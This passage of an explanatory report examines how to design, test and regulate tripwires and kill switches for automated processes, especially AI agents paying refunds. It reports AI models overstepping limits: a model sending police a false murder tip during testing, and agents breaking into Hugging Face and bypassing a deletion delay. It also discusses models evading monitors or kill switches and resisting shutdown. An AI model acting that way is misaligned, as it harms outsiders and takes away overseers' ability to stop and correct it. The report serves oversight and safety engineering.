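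Anthropic set a different kind of condition in October 2026. On 18 July, during a test on randomly chosen websites, one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police had marked the tip as spam. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the effects of this and similar cases as minimal.

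Even so, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This condition suits a failure that went unnoticed for ten weeks, because repairing one test would not have helped anyone notice the next failure. A firm that copies the condition should decide in advance how many planted failures the monitor has to catch, so that it doesn't lower the standard for "reliably" to meet a restart date.

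A firm that has to reopen before staff find the cause can restart on a scale small enough for it to bear the worst outcome. If the refund firm capped payments at five a minute and every one was wrong, 75 refunds would be final by the end of the usual 45-minute response, a loss of $3,000.

### Letting junior staff stop the work

The best-known example of a stop that needs no permission comes from aircraft carriers. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied flight operations on American carriers, following two ships under four captains. A carrier is formally a steep hierarchy, but trouble on the flight deck can develop too fast for anyone to consult a superior, so even the most junior sailor has a duty to suspend flying at once when circumstances call for it. Officers may review or criticise the decision later, but they do not punish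 a sailor for a mistaken stop and often publicly praise a correct one.

Sailors can use this right well because they know what normal work looks like. Before each landing, crews set four engines that control the cables that stop the plane. Up to a dozen people around the ship listen to the settings over the radio and react almost instantly to anything unexpected. A refund clerk who sees only individual claims has no comparable sense of what is normal. The firm could show every clerk the current refund rate beside the usual one.

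A sailor could stop a landing but could not stop a schedule that senior officers had accepted. Rochlin and colleagues also describe the Navy as a "can-do" organisation that is reluctant to admit it isn't ready until conditions are dangerous. When one carrier lost two weeks of training to save money, its crew had to finish preparing during a demanding exercise, at visibly higher risk. At the refund firm, a clerk can hold payments during a surge, but someone senior has to be able to postpone the launch of a badly tested agent.

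Toyota's assembly lines have a similar device, a cord that any worker can pull. As Jeffrey Liker explains in *The Toyota Way* (2004), the first pull calls a team leader while the line keeps moving. If the leader has not cleared the problem by the time the car reaches the next workstation, usually in under a minute, that section of the line stops. Small stocks of cars between sections keep the rest of the plant working for several minutes. Under OpenAI's new rule, work also stops unless someone shows that it can continue, but the time limit is longer.

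A cord that stops the production line is no use if workers are afraid to pull it. Former workers at a General Motors plant in Fremont, California, told the radio programme *This American Life* in 2010 that managers had never let the line stop, even for obvious defects. The plant closed in 1982 and reopened two years later as a joint venture with Toyota, with cords and many of the same workers. Its quality was soon among the best in the country. Toyota also changed the training, the teamwork and the way managers treated staff, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the cords.

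### The dispute with Perrow

Rochlin and colleagues presented the carriers as a challenge to Perrow. The debate that followed is about whether any division of authority can make a complex, tightly coupled process safe.

Perrow argued that a system that is both tightly coupled and interactively complex needs central and local control at once, and that no organisation can provide both. It needs central control because tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, so everyone has to carry out a prepared response immediately. It also needs local control because only the people closest to a strange fault can work out what is happening, and they need the freedom to act on it. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a reply to one of Perrow's later comments, reports that he still held that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high-reliability practices.

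A clean record is weak evidence against his view, because he expects such accidents to be rare. Twenty years without a major accident at a plant rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a rate higher than about one every seven years.

La Porte, Rochlin and Roberts replied, in effect, that carriers do what Perrow thought impossible by keeping a strict hierarchy for most purposes and setting it aside when planes are flying. The psychologist Karl Weick explained how this can work. Training and shared stories provide central control by giving people the same assumptions, so they act consistently even when they decide alone. The Academy of Management's *Want to improve hospitals study aircraft carriers crews* lists five principles that later writers drew from the research. One of them, deference to expertise, means that whoever knows most about a problem makes the decision, whatever their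 rank.

By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 landings with cables on the carrier USS *Enterprise*. These required about a million engine settings, and no recorded error in the settings had led to the loss of an aircraft. By the same statistical rule, the true rate of such errors is below about three in a million. But crews make up to a thousand of these settings on a busy day, so they get constant practice. The record is much weaker evidence about the rare combinations of failures that concerned Perrow.

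The political scientist Scott Sagan gave both theories a harder test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and false alarms in America's nuclear forces. If discipline, money and fear of the consequences could prevent accidents anywhere, they should have done so there. Sagan expected the evidence to favour the high-reliability researchers, but found a series of close calls that fitted Perrow's theory better. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. Someone drove onto the runway with lights flashing and stopped them.

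Sagan also doubted that organisations learn as well as the high-reliability researchers suggested, because people who fear blame leave their mistakes out of reports. La Porte objected that his group had described how some organisations do dangerous work unusually well, and had never promised freedom from accidents. The nuclear record can support either side, since close calls kept happening but none led to an accidental nuclear explosion.

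Leveson and colleagues, who think Perrow is too pessimistic, also criticise his opponents. Reliability means that something keeps doing what its designers specified, whereas safety means that the whole system doesn't cause a loss. A refund agent that pays every approved claim on time is reliable, even if it approves the wrong claims. Leveson and colleagues also doubt that the organisations in these studies belong in Perrow's most dangerous category. Rochlin and colleagues themselves noted that air traffic controllers stay well away from the limits by keeping aircraft miles apart. Some of the controllers' good record therefore comes from this slack rather than from the way they share authority.

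The carrier findings have limited application elsewhere. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the researchers studied parts of larger organisations, which were not necessarily typical of the whole. The *Enterprise* itself ran aground off San Diego in the same period, possibly in part because its exercise combined two difficult ones. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, but carriers also gained angled decks, better landing lights and radar in that time, so culture alone cannot explain the fall.

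Le Coze (2015) notes in *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that critics find Perrow's focus on technology too narrow to explain the social side of accidents. Perrow's theory of coupling and complexity does not explain why OpenAI's leaders did not know something that its responders had seen a week earlier.

In the case of a refund desk, Perrow's side has the stronger argument. Carrier crews practise every day, but a clerk may see one real fault in several years, and AI agents do not absorb habits and stories as a ship's crew does. Everyone on the desk should still have the right to stop payments, because it costs the firm little and may catch a fault that no signal covers. But the firm shouldn't rely on someone using that right where a fault can cause harm quickly.

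### Why staff switch tripwires off

Staff who disable a tripwire usually have a sensible reason, because it interrupts them every week and the accident it guards against may never happen while they work there. Michael Williams, the chief electronics technician on the Deepwater Horizon, told investigators that the rig's managers had stopped the general alarm from sounding automatically so that false alarms would not wake people at three in the morning. The rig's owner, Transocean, replied that this was accepted practice at sea and that the crew could still sound the alarm by hand.

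One exception also makes the next easier. The essay *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance* gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA's engineers disagreed with those at its contractor, Thiokol, about how much failure a seal should be able to withstand, but they agreed to go ahead anyway. The decision was defensible by itself, but it became a precedent for further compromises.

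Overrides are tempting, but they need an end date. Suppose the sudden fault occurs once every two years and costs $120,000 if the tripwire is off.

| How long the tripwire is off | Expected loss |
| --- | --- |
| One hour | $7 |
| A four-hour sale | $27 |
| A month, because nobody turned it back on | $5,000 |
| A year | $60,000 |

If the manager expects even one needless hold during the sale, at $500, switching the tripwire off for the afternoon looks like a good decision. It still does if a fault is ten times as likely that day. Most of the danger comes from forgetting to switch it back on. The refund firm could therefore allow overrides on these terms:

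- **Expiry.** The override ends by itself when the sale does, or at the end of the shift if that is sooner. Extending it takes a new request.
- **A looser limit instead of none.** The manager can raise the first limit, at which the tripwire only slows payments, from 50 requests a minute to 80. A busy sale would rarely reach 80, and the sudden fault would still cross it at once. Nobody on shift can change the limit of 100 for holding all payments or the limit of 200 for halting the agents.
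- **A log.** The software records who asked, who agreed, the reason and the end time, and shows all of this to the next shift.
- **A second person.** Someone whose targets do not depend on the number of refunds has to agree.

The log also helps managers find bad thresholds. If staff override the same limit three times in a month, the limit or the signal probably needs changing. Managers should avoid punishing staff for logged overrides, because staff would then look for ways around the tripwire that leave no record, such as splitting one large batch of refunds into several small ones.

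Mistaken stops need the same protection, and a promise in a handbook is not enough if the firm's targets contradict it. If the firm judges its duty managers by how quickly customers get their money, each needless hold counts against the manager who called it, while the whole company bears the cost of a missed fault. The firm can exclude hold time from the managers' figures and charge the $500 to a central budget.

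## Testing the tripwire and judging the result

Real faults are rare, so nearly all the evidence that a tripwire works has to come from tests. Tests that are harmless and take little effort come first, because they find mistakes that would make later tests dangerous.

| Test, in order | What it can show | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay of past data | How often the tripwire would have tripped, and how soon it would have caught known faults | Whether the stop works |
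| Live running with the action switched off | Whether data arrive in time, and how often the tripwire trips at today's demand | Whether the stop works |
| Injected faults in a copy of the system | Whether the tripwire catches and stops faults too dangerous to cause for real | Anything the copy lacks, such as the real bank |
| Real stop at a quiet hour | Whether payments stop and the bank accepts a recall | Whether the stop is fast enough at the busiest hour |
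| Unannounced drill | Whether staff notice, know what to do and can reach one another | How a different shift would cope |

In a replay, the refund firm should feed in each record at the time it originally reached the counter. If the firm uses the payment time instead, a count that arrived ten minutes late will appear to have arrived on time. The firm should also set the threshold using one year's records and replay another year's, because a threshold usually looks better on the data used to set it than on new data.

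If the tripwire runs live for a month without a false trip, the true rate could still be as high as 36 false trips a year, which would cost $18,000. A month without a holiday sale also doesn't test how the tripwire behaves during one.

Someone who did not build the tripwire should choose which faults to inject. These faults should include surges, slow faults and failures of the tripwire itself, such as a frozen counter or an expired password.

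To test the real stop, the firm could warn its bank and then, at four in the morning, submit 200 one-cent claims within a minute from customer accounts it owns. If the hold and the recall both work, it can repeat the test at busier hours. One organiser should be free to call off a drill if a real fault occurs, and everyone else should treat the alarm as real until the organiser does so.

### Testing from the fault to the stopped payment

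Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 began when its engineers used a kill switch meant to disable faulty rules in the software that filters customers' traffic. They wanted to turn off an internal testing tool, which ran through a rule in that software (Cloudflare, 2025). The engineers followed the written procedure. They had used the kill switch several times before, but never on a rule that ran another set of rules.

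The switch worked, and the software skipped the rule. A later step then looked for the rule's results, found none and crashed, so the affected websites returned errors. The mistake in that step had gone unnoticed for years. A test of the switch alone would have passed, and so would a test of the later step with every rule running. To find the fault, a tester would have had to switch off that type of rule and then run the later step.

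A stop order can also fail to reach the system it is meant to stop. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* describes how operators at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama pressed both manual shutdown buttons for a reactor on 28 June 1980. All 185 control rods should have gone fully into the core, but many did not.

The refund firm should therefore start its test with a false claim and end it by checking the bank's records to confirm that no more money went out. The gateway's log shows only that the gateway received the order.

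### What a reviewer should ask for

| Measure | How to count it | What often goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from fault to stop | From the first wrong refund to the last one that leaves the firm | The clock starts at the alarm |
| Share of injected faults caught | Separately for each kind of fault, with the number of tests | The firm gives a single percentage |
| Spurious trips | Per year, including the busiest season | Staff record only the long ones |
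| Overrides | Number, length and reason | People find ways around the tripwire that leave no record |
| Time to restart | From the stop until the backlog is clear | The clock stops at the first new refund |
| Actions completed after the stop order | Refunds, e-mails and changes to accounts | The firm counts only payments |

The reviewer should ask for the slowest stop as well as the average. If 19 tests take one minute each and the twentieth takes 40, the average is just under three minutes, which looks safe, but a 40-minute stop, plus five minutes for the recall, would cost the firm $120,000. An overall detection rate can also be misleading, because a tripwire that catches 90 of 100 injected faults may have missed every slow fault.

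### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose a tripwire fails in a fraction p of faults. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance is below 5 per cent, the firm can rule out a failure rate as high as p with 95 per cent confidence. The limit is at

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Tests passed without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
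| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure raises the number of tests needed to show 1 per cent from about 300 to about 470.

The rule also works for events counted over time. Johnson and Ma (2023), in *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, found no reactor shutdowns involving a loss of outside power in 2022, over 86 reactor-years of operation. The upper limit on the rate of such shutdowns is 3/86, or about 0.035 per reactor-year.

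Testing cannot confirm very low failure rates. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, experts in the 1970s disagreed about how often a reactor would fail to shut down when it should. Some thought the rate might be as high as once in 1,000 reactor-years, and others put it well below once in a million. US reactors ran for about 3,125 reactor-years between 1988 and 2022. Even if no reactor had failed to shut down when needed in that period, the record would barely rule out a rate of once in 1,000 reactor-years. Confirming a rate below once in a million would take three million reactor-years.

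A computer can inject 300 faults into a copy of the refund system in 15 hours, at three minutes each. Observing 300 real stops would take almost six years at one a week. Twelve monthly drills without a failure show only that staff fail less than about 22 per cent of the time.

Whether more tests are worthwhile depends on the loss. If the sudden fault occurs every two years and costs $120,000 when the tripwire misses it, a tripwire that fails 10 per cent of the time costs the firm $6,000 a year, and one that fails 1 per cent of the time costs $600. Going from 30 tests to 300 is worth at most $5,400 a year, which easily pays for 270 more runs on a computer but hardly for 270 real stops.

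All of this assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the faults the firm will meet. Repeating the same surge three hundred times shows little more than running it once, so testers should vary its size, speed, currency and time of day.

### When the AI model or its tools change

Three hundred passes are evidence only about the system as it was tested. If the firm gives its agents a new model, they may work faster, fail in new ways or find new routes around a refusal. If it changes the model behind an AI reviewer, the old detection rate no longer applies. A new tool can matter even more, because it may let agents pay customers without going through the gateway, much as an agent's command to Railway's programming interface bypassed the 48-hour delay on deletions.

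Some earlier test results remain valid after a change to the system. A counter at the gateway doesn't interpret text, so its tests remain valid as long as every payment still passes through it, although the normal refund rate may have changed. The firm should repeat the injected faults and at least one real stop after any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its permissions. It should keep the faults from earlier tests so that retesting takes hours rather than weeks.

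A supplier may also update a hosted model without telling its customers. The firm can ask for a fixed version and give the reviewer the same 100 known cases every night. If the reviewer usually catches about 90 but catches only 75 one night, the model has probably changed. The cases should look like ordinary work, in case the model handles obvious tests differently.

### Unplanned shutdowns of US reactors

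The American nuclear industry has counted its trips for more than 40 years. NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* defines a scram as a sudden reactor shutdown, usually by rapid insertion of control rods, which may be automatic or manual. The regulator's indicator is

unplanned scrams in the last four quarters ÷ hours of operation in those quarters × 7,000

where the hours are those in which the reactor's chain reaction was sustaining itself. NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) explains that 7,000 hours is about a year of running at 80 per cent availability. Shutdowns planned as part of a test do not count. A reactor with two unplanned scrams in 8,000 hours scores 1.75.

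In 1980, plants averaged 7.3 automatic scrams each on this scale, according to PNNL, a US government laboratory. The later figures in the table are sums of yearly counts from Johnson and Ma, which include manual shutdowns. Their "general" trips begin with a fault that does not directly affect the plant's ability to remove heat.

| | 1988–1992 | 2018–2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor-years of operation | 400 | 445 |
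| General trips | 974 | 194 |
| General trips per reactor-year | 2.4 | 0.44 |
| Trips involving loss of the condenser, which normally removes the reactor's heat | 95 | 12 |

*Operating Reactor Scrams*, a compilation of NRC data by the industry website NukeWorker, shows 69 scrams in 2013, the highest annual total since 2011, and an average of 41 a year over the last five full years. It lists 19 for 2026 up to 10 November. Reactors recently took about 11 days on average to return to 95 per cent power, so each needless trip is expensive.

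### Better operation or higher thresholds?

A falling count of shutdowns can mean that less is going wrong or that the safeguard has become harder to trigger. *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators* (Taylor, 1989) includes a warning about the second possibility from Zack Pate, president of the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Pate feared that pressure to reduce scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns) would make operators hesitate to shut a reactor down and lead technicians to make "unconservative adjustments or calibrations". Operators had already been slow to act in several recent events, though Pate could not directly attribute the delays to pressure from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

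Pate also described a plant where NRC officials pressed for a smaller backlog of repairs. Staff became reluctant to report defects, and INPO's inspectors found an unusually large share of them missing from the records. The NRC's staff denied that it was misusing such figures. INPO had an interest in the matter because it represented the plants the NRC was judging. But staff could also become reluctant to report defects at any firm that rewards managers for having few trips.

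The NRC later tested a replacement indicator because some in the industry thought that counting manual scrams discouraged operators from starting them. NRC (2002) found that the new indicator would probably have missed 13 of the 92 scrams in 2000 and would still have given operators a reason to avoid a manual scram. The NRC kept the old indicator. Leaving out manual scrams altogether would have hidden many scrams, since 315 of the 779 that NukeWorker lists from 2011 onward were manual.

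On balance, the reactor record suggests better operation. A reactor that loses its condenser can hardly keep running at power, whatever its trip settings. The rate of condenser losses fell about ninefold, while the rate of general trips fell less than sixfold. Plants also have to justify their trip settings in a safety analysis, so staff cannot simply raise them to improve the figures.

The NRC also treats a long decline in emergency system activations as a sign of fewer problems. *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results* shows that activations fell from 0.29 per reactor in 1999 to 0.14 in 2008. This is weaker evidence, because those systems also activate only when a threshold is crossed.

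Fewer trips do not show that the safeguards have become more reliable. The NRC tracks accident precursors, which are events and equipment faults that raise the chance of damage to a reactor's core. From 2014 to 2023 precursors became rarer overall, but there was no clear trend in the most serious ones or in those that consisted of degraded equipment.

A count of trips is also only a rough way to compare plants. The NRC set the threshold that can prompt extra attention so that about 95 per cent of plants would stay within it. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2020) reports that the indicators as a group could generally separate poor plants from superior ones, but were less useful for average plants.

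The NRC has a second indicator for scrams with complications. In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, Riti (2026) proposes on behalf of the industry to drop it, partly because the NRC follows up every unplanned scram anyway. A firm with no outside inspector doesn't get that follow-up, so it should keep a separate count of trips that went badly.

The refund firm can raise a threshold in a minute, so it has more reason than a nuclear plant to distrust a fall in the number of trips. It can test whether a higher threshold caused the fall by replaying this year's records against last year's threshold. Suppose it raised the threshold from 50 refunds a minute to 80, and trips fell from 24 a year to six. If the old threshold would still have tripped 23 times this year, almost all of the drop came from raising it.

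### Checklist for accepting or refusing a tripwire

A reviewer should reject a tripwire that fails on any line. Until the tripwire passes, the firm can keep the process off or run it at a volume small enough that the firm could bear the worst outcome.

| Subject | Accept if | Refuse if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | The designer has named the loss and worked out the time to harm for sudden and slow faults | Nobody knows when the damage becomes permanent |
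| Speed | The slowest measured stop, including any recall, fits within that time with a margin | The firm offers an average or an estimate |
| Whole path | A recent test ran from a fault to the stopped effect in the live system | The firm has tested only the parts |
| Detection | Results cover each kind of fault, with enough tests to support the claimed rate | The firm gives a percentage without the number of tests |
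| Spurious trips | Replay and live running included a busy season, and the firm can bear the cost | The evidence comes from quiet weeks |
| Lost signal | The process goes to a safe state when the tripwire falls silent | The process carries on unprotected |
| Independence | The agents cannot alter the signal, the threshold or the stop | The agents and the tripwire share credentials |
| Unfinished work | Every action that can complete after the stop order has a remedy | Nobody has counted those actions |
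| Knock-on effects | The rest of the system can carry any work that the stop moves to it | The stop could set off other trips |
| People | An unannounced drill succeeded on a night or holiday shift | The plan depends on one person answering |
| Overrides | They expire by themselves and leave a record | Staff can switch the tripwire off indefinitely |
| Restart | Written conditions exist, and someone without a stake in the volume approves | Whoever is under most pressure decides |
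| Changes | A new model, tool, permission or threshold triggers new tests | A supplier can change the model without the firm noticing |

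## What laws and regulators require

Few laws require as much as that checklist. Apart from the rules for plants such as nuclear reactors, the most specific duties fall on firms that trade shares by computer. The duties for AI are newer and looser, and most are not yet in force. None of the binding duties would cover a refund desk.

### Share trading in the United States

The SEC adopted its market access rule in 2010. The text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), binds every broker or dealer that trades directly on an exchange or lets customers trade there through its connection. The firm's controls must reject an order before it reaches the market if

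- it would take the customer or the firm past a credit or capital limit set in advance,
- its price or size is out of bounds, either alone or together with other orders over a short period, or
- it looks like a duplicate.

Only software can do this at the speed of modern trading, so in practice the rule requires an automatic safeguard. The firm sets the limits, as long as they are "appropriate". The rule doesn't require a way to cancel orders already sent.

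The broker must keep the financial limits under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer cannot set them. It must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The certification makes one person answerable, but it doesn't show that a limit can stop an order, and the crucial limit at Knight Capital could not.

The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists failings that its examiners found. Some brokers had set limits too loosely for their business, or could not explain why a limit was reasonable. Some raised limits during the day without approval and did not make sure they came down again. Others relied on a supplier's controls without understanding them, or kept no record of which controls their yearly review had covered. The report gives no counts, so it does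 not show how common these failings are. The good practices it lists include checking that hard blocks trigger and testing them with difficult cases, such as a large order in a thinly traded share.

### Share trading in Europe

European rules cover stopping trading problems as well as preventing them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which Britain kept after leaving the EU, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. They must also know which algorithm, and which trader or client, each order came from. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders at once, though a firm does not need a single button for this.

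The regulation also requires firms to have a tripwire that counts how many times a trading strategy has run and, after a set number of repeats, disables the system until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Knight's router had lost a counter that did a similar job.

For other problems, the regulation relies on people. Monitoring software has to raise an alert within five seconds, and staff then have to act "as soon as possible". At Knight's average rate, a firm would accumulate more than $12 million of unwanted shares in those five seconds. If the firm wants to send an order that its limits have blocked, risk staff have to check it and a designated person has to authorise it. The exception may cover only that trade.

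Every year, firms must test whether their controls, including the cancel function, can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months. A fault can produce well over that volume. If the refund firm's busiest minute in six months had 60 refunds, the same rule would require a test at 120, while the sudden fault produces 200. The regulation also bars these tests from affecting live trading, so a firm could pass them every year without ever having cancelled real orders in bulk.

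ESMA and national regulators examined these controls in 2024, following the market crash that Citigroup's mistaken order had caused two years earlier. Most firms had built the controls into their trading, but ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) describes their practices as "often divergent and not always robust". The briefing is not binding, but it does set out how ESMA reads the binding rules:

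- Traders must not be able to get round a hard block by slicing an order into smaller pieces.
- Limits have to apply to the whole order as well as to each piece, with a running total to catch a program stuck in a loop.
- A firm that uses a supplier's algorithm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.
- Small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. ESMA suggests considering a retest after any change to thresholds, alert triggers or kill-switch logic, and after retraining a machine-learning component.

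The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covered ten firms that trade with their own money. It found that all ten had adequate controls on outgoing orders, but some had not settled who was responsible for those controls, and some compliance staff barely understood them. Firms that used a supplier's algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations to test them. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required formal attestations from two firms to make sure they improved. The sample is small, and there is no comparison with firms outside the rules, but the findings are consistent with the idea that a detailed law gets firms to install controls more reliably than it gets firms to look after them.

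### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a way to stop high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, assesses people's credit or forms a safety component of a medical device. ESMA points out that AI that trades shares is not currently among the Act's high-risk uses.

Article 14 requires the system's provider, usually the company that developed it, to design the system so that people can oversee it. Where appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Requiring a safe state is good because many stops leave work half finished. But the Act sets no time limit for the stop and does not require it to be automatic.

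Article 26 requires an organisation that uses the system to monitor it and to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the organisation has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A firm whose hiring agent seemed to be rejecting women unfairly would probably have to do this.

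These duties have not started. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Handling refunds is not a listed use.

### Proposed laws in the United States and Britain

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would regulate AI companies rather than the firms that use their models. It would cover a company that offers others access to an AI system, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and built it with computing power worth more than $100 million. The Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to be able to stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the whole system down.

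The department could also order a company to act once it had determined that a serious incident had occurred. The bill counts four kinds of incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down;
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage;
- a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor;
- a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

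A company that ignored an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. At that rate, the smallest company covered would owe a year's revenue from the system after 25 days.

The bill does not require automatic shutdown or tests of the shutdown. The department would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a model down or moving dependent work to a backup. Before issuing an order, it would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. This process might be fast enough to stop a break-in that lasts days, but not a deletion that takes nine seconds.

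Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The bill excludes anything that happens in "structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a security test when they broke in, so lawyers could argue over whether the exclusion still applies once agents have escaped from a test.

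Congress has not passed the bill, and the sponsors will have to introduce it again if it doesn't pass before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Three broader proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). In Britain, the government rejected an amendment that would have created a kill-switch duty for AI.

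### Official advice

Most firms that use AI agents therefore have only advice to follow. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends having mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems that stray from their intended use, and making sure people know who is responsible for using those mechanisms. It also recommends measuring how quickly the organisation responds to failures, but suggests no target.

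Guidance from May 2026 comes closest to recommending a tripwire for AI agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It advises organisations to restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly, and to let monitoring software trigger a pause. The agencies also say that people should be able to interrupt a running task, and that the organisation should be able to return to an earlier version that worked. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for finding dangerous interactions.

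The guidance's most demanding advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Paying out a firm's money hardly fits that description, so a firm that followed the guidance strictly might not let an agent pay refunds at all.

Britain's cyber security agency is working with partners on formal guidance to replace its interim advice of August 2026, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

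### The requirements compared

| Text | Who is bound | What must be stoppable | Who or what stops it | How fast | Automatic? | Tested? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US market access rule, in force | Brokers and dealers with access to an exchange | Orders that break a limit | The broker's software | Before the order reaches the market | Yes | Yearly review and certification |
| EU and UK trading regulation, in force | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Orders that break a limit, strategies that keep repeating, and all open orders | Software for the limits and repeats, staff for a mass cancellation | Limits act before entry, and cancellation must be immediate | Yes, except for mass cancellation | Yearly, away from live trading |
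| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and users of high-risk AI | The AI system | People whom the user assigns | No time limit | Not required | The provider tests the system before sale, with no separate rule for the stop |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a bill | Large companies that offer access to costly AI models | The model, or some users' access to it | The company, by itself or under a government order | "As soon as practicable" after an order | Not required | Not required, but the government checks that the company has obeyed an order |
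| NIST framework, voluntary | Nobody | AI systems that stray from their intended use | People whom the organisation names | No target | Not specified | Regular safety evaluation |
| Six agencies' guidance, voluntary | Nobody | An agent's tasks and permissions | Software, and people who watch the agent | No target | Recommended | Recommended for incident response |

### Should the law require a shutdown control?

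The best reason for a legal duty is that some of the harm a firm causes may fall on others. The refund firm loses its own money when its system fails, so it has good reason to buy a tripwire even if no law requires one. A trading firm's mistaken orders also move prices for everyone else, so ESMA treats them as a danger to the whole market. Similarly, when an AI company's agents break into another business, that business suffers much of the harm.

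A legal duty can also make companies prepare for a partial stop, which they might otherwise put off. Anthropic was not ready for one in June 2026, when it disabled two models for everyone. The bill would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts, which would push them to build controls that can stop one group without stopping everyone.

Businesses that rely on a model have reason to worry about an order to shut it down, as TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes. An order could also be mistaken. Under the bill, the company could ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force while the department took up to five days to answer. If the refund firm depended on that model and its staff could handle only a tenth of the claims, nearly 130,000 claims would be waiting after five days. The bill requires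 the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, but a shop's refunds would be unlikely to count.

The German broadcaster DW reports two other concerns. A sufficiently advanced model might get around a kill switch, and the law would still depend on the cooperation of companies that want to make a profit. The bill's penalties and inspections partly address the concern about cooperation, but the risk of evasion is harder to dismiss. Cutting power to a company's own servers would stop the copies running there, whatever the model did, but not copies elsewhere. A developer also could not switch off a model that other people had downloaded and were running on their own machines.

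Companies may also install a switch to satisfy the law and never find out whether it works, as with the unconnected emergency stop button at Buncefield. A duty to test the switch would therefore add more protection than a duty to have one, but the AI bill does not require testing.

On balance, the case for a legal duty is good where a fault can hurt outsiders, as long as the law also requires tests and allows a partial stop. But a switch at the AI supplier does little for a firm whose own process can do lasting damage in half an hour. That firm would benefit more from copying the European trading rule on repeated executions, under which the software stops automatically after a set number of executions and only a named person can restart it.
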